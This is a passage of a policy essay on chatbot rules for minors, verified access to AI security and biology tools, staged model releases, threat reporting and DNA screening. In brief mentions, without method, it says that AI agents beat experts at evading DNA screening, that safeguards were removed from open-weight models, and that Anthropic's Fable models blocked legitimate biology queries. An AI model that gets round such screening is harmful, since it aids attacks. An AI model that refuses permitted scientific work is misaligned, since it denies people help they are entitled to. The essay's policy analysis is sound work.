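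The main duties start in July 2027. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets operators either determine users' ages, mainly from the device signal, or apply most of the child protections to everyone. By default, children will get one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no lasting memory of earlier chats. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Because the daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, a teenager who reaches it can switch to a competitor's.

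Under California's new restrictions on chatbots, when a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, an operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must also try to tell a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, describes the duty too broadly, writing that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

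Newsom signed 13 child-safety bills that day. Another of them places a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for under-16s, CalMatters reports.

### Laws elsewhere, and what they aim at

Congress has not yet agreed on a federal law. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify users' ages, but it does not appear to have passed. The House approved a separate package of child-safety measures in June 2026 (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, some on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon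 Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)).

| Measure | Status | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Self-harm, sexual content, mistaking a chatbot for a person |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed September 2026, main duties from July 2027 | Self-harm, emotional dependence, sexual content |
| US, GUARD Act | Proposed | Companionship, sexual content, self-harm |
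| Australia, online safety codes | In force for chatbots since March 2026 | Sexual content, self-harm, graphic violence |
| Britain, Online Safety Act | In force, but covers only some chatbots | Illegal content, pornography, self-harm |
| EU, AI Act | Ban on exploiting age-related vulnerability in force since February 2025 | Harmful manipulation |
| China, generative AI rules | In force since 2023, stricter rules drafted in December 2025 | Addiction and emotional dependence |

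The British government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The European Parliament called in November 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, but its resolution has no legal force. China's 2025 draft rules would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

None of these measures is mainly about information that a minor could use to hurt someone else. Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when the user is a child. More than half concern attachment or dependence, such as simulating romance or flattering the child excessively. The list includes encouraging a child to harm others and depicting someone in a sexual deepfake. It does not include explaining how to break into a computer, and a chatbot that did so in a neutral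 tone would not clearly fall under any other item.

That choice of targets fits the lawsuits that prompted the legislation. It also means these laws may do little about the cybercrime described earlier, even if they work perfectly. The Japanese teenagers wanted help with code, and the laws leave companies to decide whether to restrict that help.

### What happened with social media

Nobody appears to have measured whether an age limit on chatbots reduces harm by minors. Some indirect evidence comes from social media, where companies have set minimum ages for much longer.

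A false age given at sign-up persists as the child grows older. Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had a registered age of at least 18. Many had probably not claimed to be adults when they signed up. If an eight-year-old claims to be 13, the account will list the child as 18 five years later, just when protections for teenagers should begin to apply.

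Australia banned under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. Within weeks, the companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than twice the number of Australians aged 10 to 15. Many children must have had several accounts, so the total is a poor measure of how many stopped using social media. When British websites had to introduce age checks for pornography in July 2025, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose sharply. Some of those users were adults who didn't want to identify themselves, so the rise doesn't show how many children evaded the checks.

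China's experience with time limits is discouraging. From 2019, it restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of play in a 2023 study and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data did not separate minors from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. California's two-hour limit could work better than China's, because the company has to build it into the product.

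Even though some users evade age restrictions, the restrictions still protect others, such as a nine-year-old who gives up at the first obstacle or a teenager who asks a dangerous question on impulse. The people most likely to get past a check are determined, technically able or close to 18, and several of the young offenders described earlier were all three. Protections for minors also end at 18. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had reached that age by the time of the shooting, so the protections would no longer have applied to her, even if they had worked earlier.

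### Privacy, learning and the right to information

The most common objection is that finding minors means checking everyone. Adults have to hand over a document, a picture of their face or a record of their behaviour, and someone may steal it. In 2025, hackers broke into a support company used by the chat service Discord and may have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to prove their age. Supporters reply that a company can use the device signal or delete images quickly. Adam's Law also lets operators skip age checks if they give everyone the protections meant for children, but adults would then have the children's time limits until the operator knew they were adults.

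Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from a technology policy think tank, argues that age verification and blanket bans have already failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that the nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in US states could produce a patchwork of rules. The concern about losing useful tools is reasonable, since schoolwork is one of teenagers' main uses of chatbots, but it is a better argument against bans than against teenage versions, which still help with homework. The tests of ChatGPT suggest that lawmakers shouldn't rely on parental controls alone.

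*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt. If general assistants were exempt, the rules would not cover the chatbots that most teenagers use.

Excluded teenagers may also move to services with fewer safeguards. How much this matters depends on the harm. A lonely 14-year-old may well look for another companion chatbot, while few pupils would install an open-weight model to finish an essay. In the terrorism benchmark, models with their safeguards removed complied with almost every request, so even a few teenagers switching to them could offset part of the benefit of an age limit. A law that covers every service gives teenagers less reason to switch companies, but it can't restrict a model running on a home computer.

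Digital rights groups argue that minors also have a right to information, which the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises. A teenager may want to ask about sexuality, abuse or drugs without involving a parent. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) makes a related objection to a federal bill. Adam's Law partly addresses these concerns by allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and by exempting parental alerts that could put the child in serious danger. It can't stop a nervous company from refusing more than the law requires, which would mainly harm teenagers who have no adult they can safely ask.

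## Controls that do not depend on age

Age limits cannot stop adults, who probably account for most misuse by unskilled people. In Japan, 167 of the 248 people police caught for unauthorised computer access in 2025 were 20 or older, and about two thirds of those arrested in the EU that year on suspicion of terrorist links were adults. These figures cover offenders of every skill level, but there is no reason to think the unskilled ones are mostly children, except perhaps among makers of school deepfakes.

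### How verified access works

Verified access limits some capabilities to users whose identity or profession a company has checked. It is most useful in fields where blocking dangerous requests would also block legitimate work. For example, a security tester checking an employer's network asks many of the same questions as a criminal.

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, requires individuals to have a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. The check covers a government document and signals such as the state of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The security key makes a verified account harder to steal, which matters because the attacker in Addis Ababa had used other people's copies of Claude.

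Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and the requirements rise with the danger of the work.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individual adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to specialised security models |
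| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individual adults and organisations | Malware analysis, response to break-ins, checking of flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Some safeguards still apply after approval. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, attacks that knock services offline and several other activities. By default, it also keeps records of approved users' conversations to look for misuse.

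The rules for biology are stricter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations, which must report any suspected misuse to the company within 24 hours. OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to eligible institutions. Anthropic also has a verification programme for life scientists.

### Errors and burdens

OpenAI removed some people's Daybreak access after finding a fault in its verification process, and calls this "our error" on its help page. The company doesn't say how many people lost access or whether the fault had given access to anyone who should have failed verification. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block work that a user's tier allows.

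Access is hardest for people without an employer. OpenAI rejects anyone its check identifies as under 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. An adult student can apply but must pay for a plan and own a suitable key. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, so an independent researcher can get the lowest tier fairly easily. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised industry credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, which excludes someone working alone. Anthropic may also refuse organisations because of the legal environment they work in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

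In biology, a student can get access through a university because OpenAI's approved uses include supervised scientific education, but an amateur in a community laboratory cannot get access this way. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its Fable models blocked professional biology and drug development queries, which left most scientists in those fields with its less capable Opus models.

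There appears to be no published evidence that verified access reduces harm. An identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends, and a novice with a genuine passport could lie about their work. The check should still deter some people, because the company knows whom to report. Chan and colleagues point out that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, and the US Army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would presumably have passed any professional check. To show whether the programmes work, companies would need to publish how often they reject legitimate applicants and how often approved users break the rules.

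### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A company can also withhold a model from the public and release it in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, an initiative to give defenders a head start in finding flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations.

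Anthropic developed the Fable models for everyone else, with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. So by November the safeguards separated ordinary users from Mythos, and someone who got past them would gain much of the restricted capability. Individuals with Defense Access could use Mythos 5.2 by December, eight months after the first restricted release.

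Defenders used the head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. It is much less clear how many they repaired before attackers found them, and nobody appears to have estimated how many attacks the delay prevented. One company's restraint also has a limited effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later matched Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack, and the models in RAND's retest were already on sale to the public in April.

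### The US government's part in deciding who gets access

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that provided for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models before their release and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It had restored both by 1 July, but Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations.

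RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that part of the dispute was about a perceived way around the models' safeguards that adversaries might exploit. Amateurs might exploit it as well as foreign governments, but a rule based on nationality doesn't restrict amateurs who are American. If Anthropic had been able to follow the directive exactly, an American with no training would have kept access to Fable 5 while a British security professional lost it.

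Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration reportedly approved the release. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to the secret criteria and the lack of clear rules for judicial review, which he argues would let a president favour political allies or a particular company.

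The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials consider misuse by novices or whether the reviews have prevented any.

### When companies tell the police

Monitoring can catch people whom earlier checks did not stop. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its software sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may contact police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to protect users' privacy. The company had decided that the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages did not meet its threshold for contacting police.

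OpenAI has since relaxed the threshold. It told the Canadian government that a case may now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. Other chatbot companies generally reserve the right to report emergencies but explain their thresholds in less detail.

Canadian privacy law lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard on when AI companies must report threats. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot.

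Supporters of a legal duty can cite *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient, while a reviewer at an AI company may see only a few messages from a stranger who could be writing a crime novel.

Mistaken reports to police are hard to avoid when a chatbot has so many users. Suppose 1,000 of its 900 million users are planning serious violence, and detection software catches 900 of them but also flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 90,000 harmless people. If reviewers cleared 95% of the harmless people and reported 80% of the 900 real cases, police would receive 720 correct reports and 4,500 mistaken ones.

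A mistaken report can bring armed police to the home of someone in distress, and fear of being reported may discourage people from discussing violent thoughts with anyone. A law that punished companies only for failing to report cases would encourage them to report too much. US companies already have to report child abuse images they find, and in 2025 Amazon sent more than a million reports that investigators could not act on. A better rule would set a threshold for reporting, require human review and make companies publish how many reports they send. There are no public figures on how many referrals from chatbot companies have prevented violence.

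### Screening DNA orders and restricting materials

Someone who knows how to do harm may still need materials. A control on those materials works the same way whether the knowledge came from a chatbot, a library or an accomplice. In the hypothetical example at the beginning, perfect knowledge raised an amateur's chance of success from 0.25% to 1.25%. Reducing the chance of obtaining the materials from 50% to 10% would bring it back to 0.25% without any controls on AI models.

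In biology, the most natural place for such a control is the purchase of synthetic DNA. Chan and colleagues describe this as the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, however someone produced the design. Many suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check their customers. This screening began as a voluntary practice and has gaps. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of a pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

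AI may widen the gaps, because it can design sequences that keep a dangerous function without closely resembling anything on the list. Chan and colleagues report that, in one benchmark, every AI agent tested beat the typical expert at evading screening. But Microsoft scientists and several screening companies reported in 2025 that updated screening software caught about 97% of the AI-redesigned sequences most likely to work. Small machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory are a harder problem, since there may be no supplier to check the order.

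EU law bars the public from buying certain explosive ingredients above set concentrations, although countries can license some purchases. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The EU introduced these rules in 2021 to strengthen earlier ones, because the threat from homemade explosives remained high. It is hard to measure how many attacks such rules prevent, since bombings are rare and attackers can switch to knives or vehicles.

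Better evidence comes from suicide prevention. Britain limited the pack size of a common painkiller in 1998. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that deaths from overdoses of the drug in England and Wales were 43% lower over the following 11 years than expected from earlier trends. A determined person could get around the limit, so it probably worked mainly by delaying people acting on impulse. Some teenagers who ask a chatbot about self-harm may also be acting on impulse.

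### Repairing software faster

Computer crime requires a weakness to exploit but no physical materials. Once a company repairs a flaw, neither an expert nor a beginner with an AI agent can use it. According to Just Security, the June executive order set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily work together on software flaws.

Finding software flaws is now much easier than getting everyone to install the fixes. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so organisations that update late may be in more danger than before its release. Hospitals, schools and small firms would benefit most from automatic updates because they often run old software without specialist staff, but no comparable measure exists for fake nude pictures of classmates.

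### Steering young hackers into lawful work

Several countries try to redirect young hackers instead of prosecuting them. The UK's Cyber Choices programme warns young people about the law and shows them legal ways to use their skills. In the Netherlands, Hack_Right offers young offenders training, coaching and contact with security professionals.

Researchers have evaluated Hack_Right through interviews and case files, but the studies had too few participants to show whether it reduces reoffending. The best evidence is for a simpler measure, which Britain's National Crime Agency tried from late 2017 to mid-2018. It bought search advertisements warning people who looked for website-attack services that such attacks were illegal. Ben Collier and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found in 2019 that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American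 targets kept rising. Other differences between the countries could explain part of the gap, but the result is encouraging for such a cheap measure.

Lawful outlets don't work for everyone. The teenager suspected of attacking the Kaikatsu Club internet cafes had already won awards in competitions. These programmes also depend on participants having a talent worth redirecting, and AI agents may let people with little skill or interest in computers commit offences. OpenAI's age rule for verified access keeps a 16-year-old who wants to do legal security work from using the tools that professionals use.

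### What open-weight models put out of reach

Identity checks, bans and monitoring all require a company that controls the account. Once a developer publishes a model's files, it cannot withdraw them or see what people do with them. Users can also remove the safeguards, as someone had done with the most compliant models in the terrorism benchmark.

Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were already fully open-source. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data offers only partial protection. The developers of one DNA model excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers restored some of the model's missing ability with those viruses by training it further.

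Open-weight models trail the leading ones by months. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at about three months in late 2025. The AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking in 2025. At that lag, open-weight models would match the models in RAND's retest between October 2026 and February 2027. The gap has since narrowed, so some may already match them. If open-weight models can keep up with the most recent jumps in ability, they would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, around the middle of 2027.

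Governments have few ways to close this gap. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the US government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A US law would not bind developers in China, who make the best open-weight models. But the largest models need expensive computers, so many people use them through hosting companies, which could check and monitor their customers.

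Controls on accounts still cover most known cases. Where reports name the AI system that an amateur hacker or violent plotter used, it is usually ChatGPT or Claude. That may partly reflect how such cases come to light, since a company can't report a conversation with a model running on someone's own computer. DNA screening, limits on explosives ingredients and software patches will still work if more offenders move to open-weight models, because these controls don't depend on knowing which model someone used.
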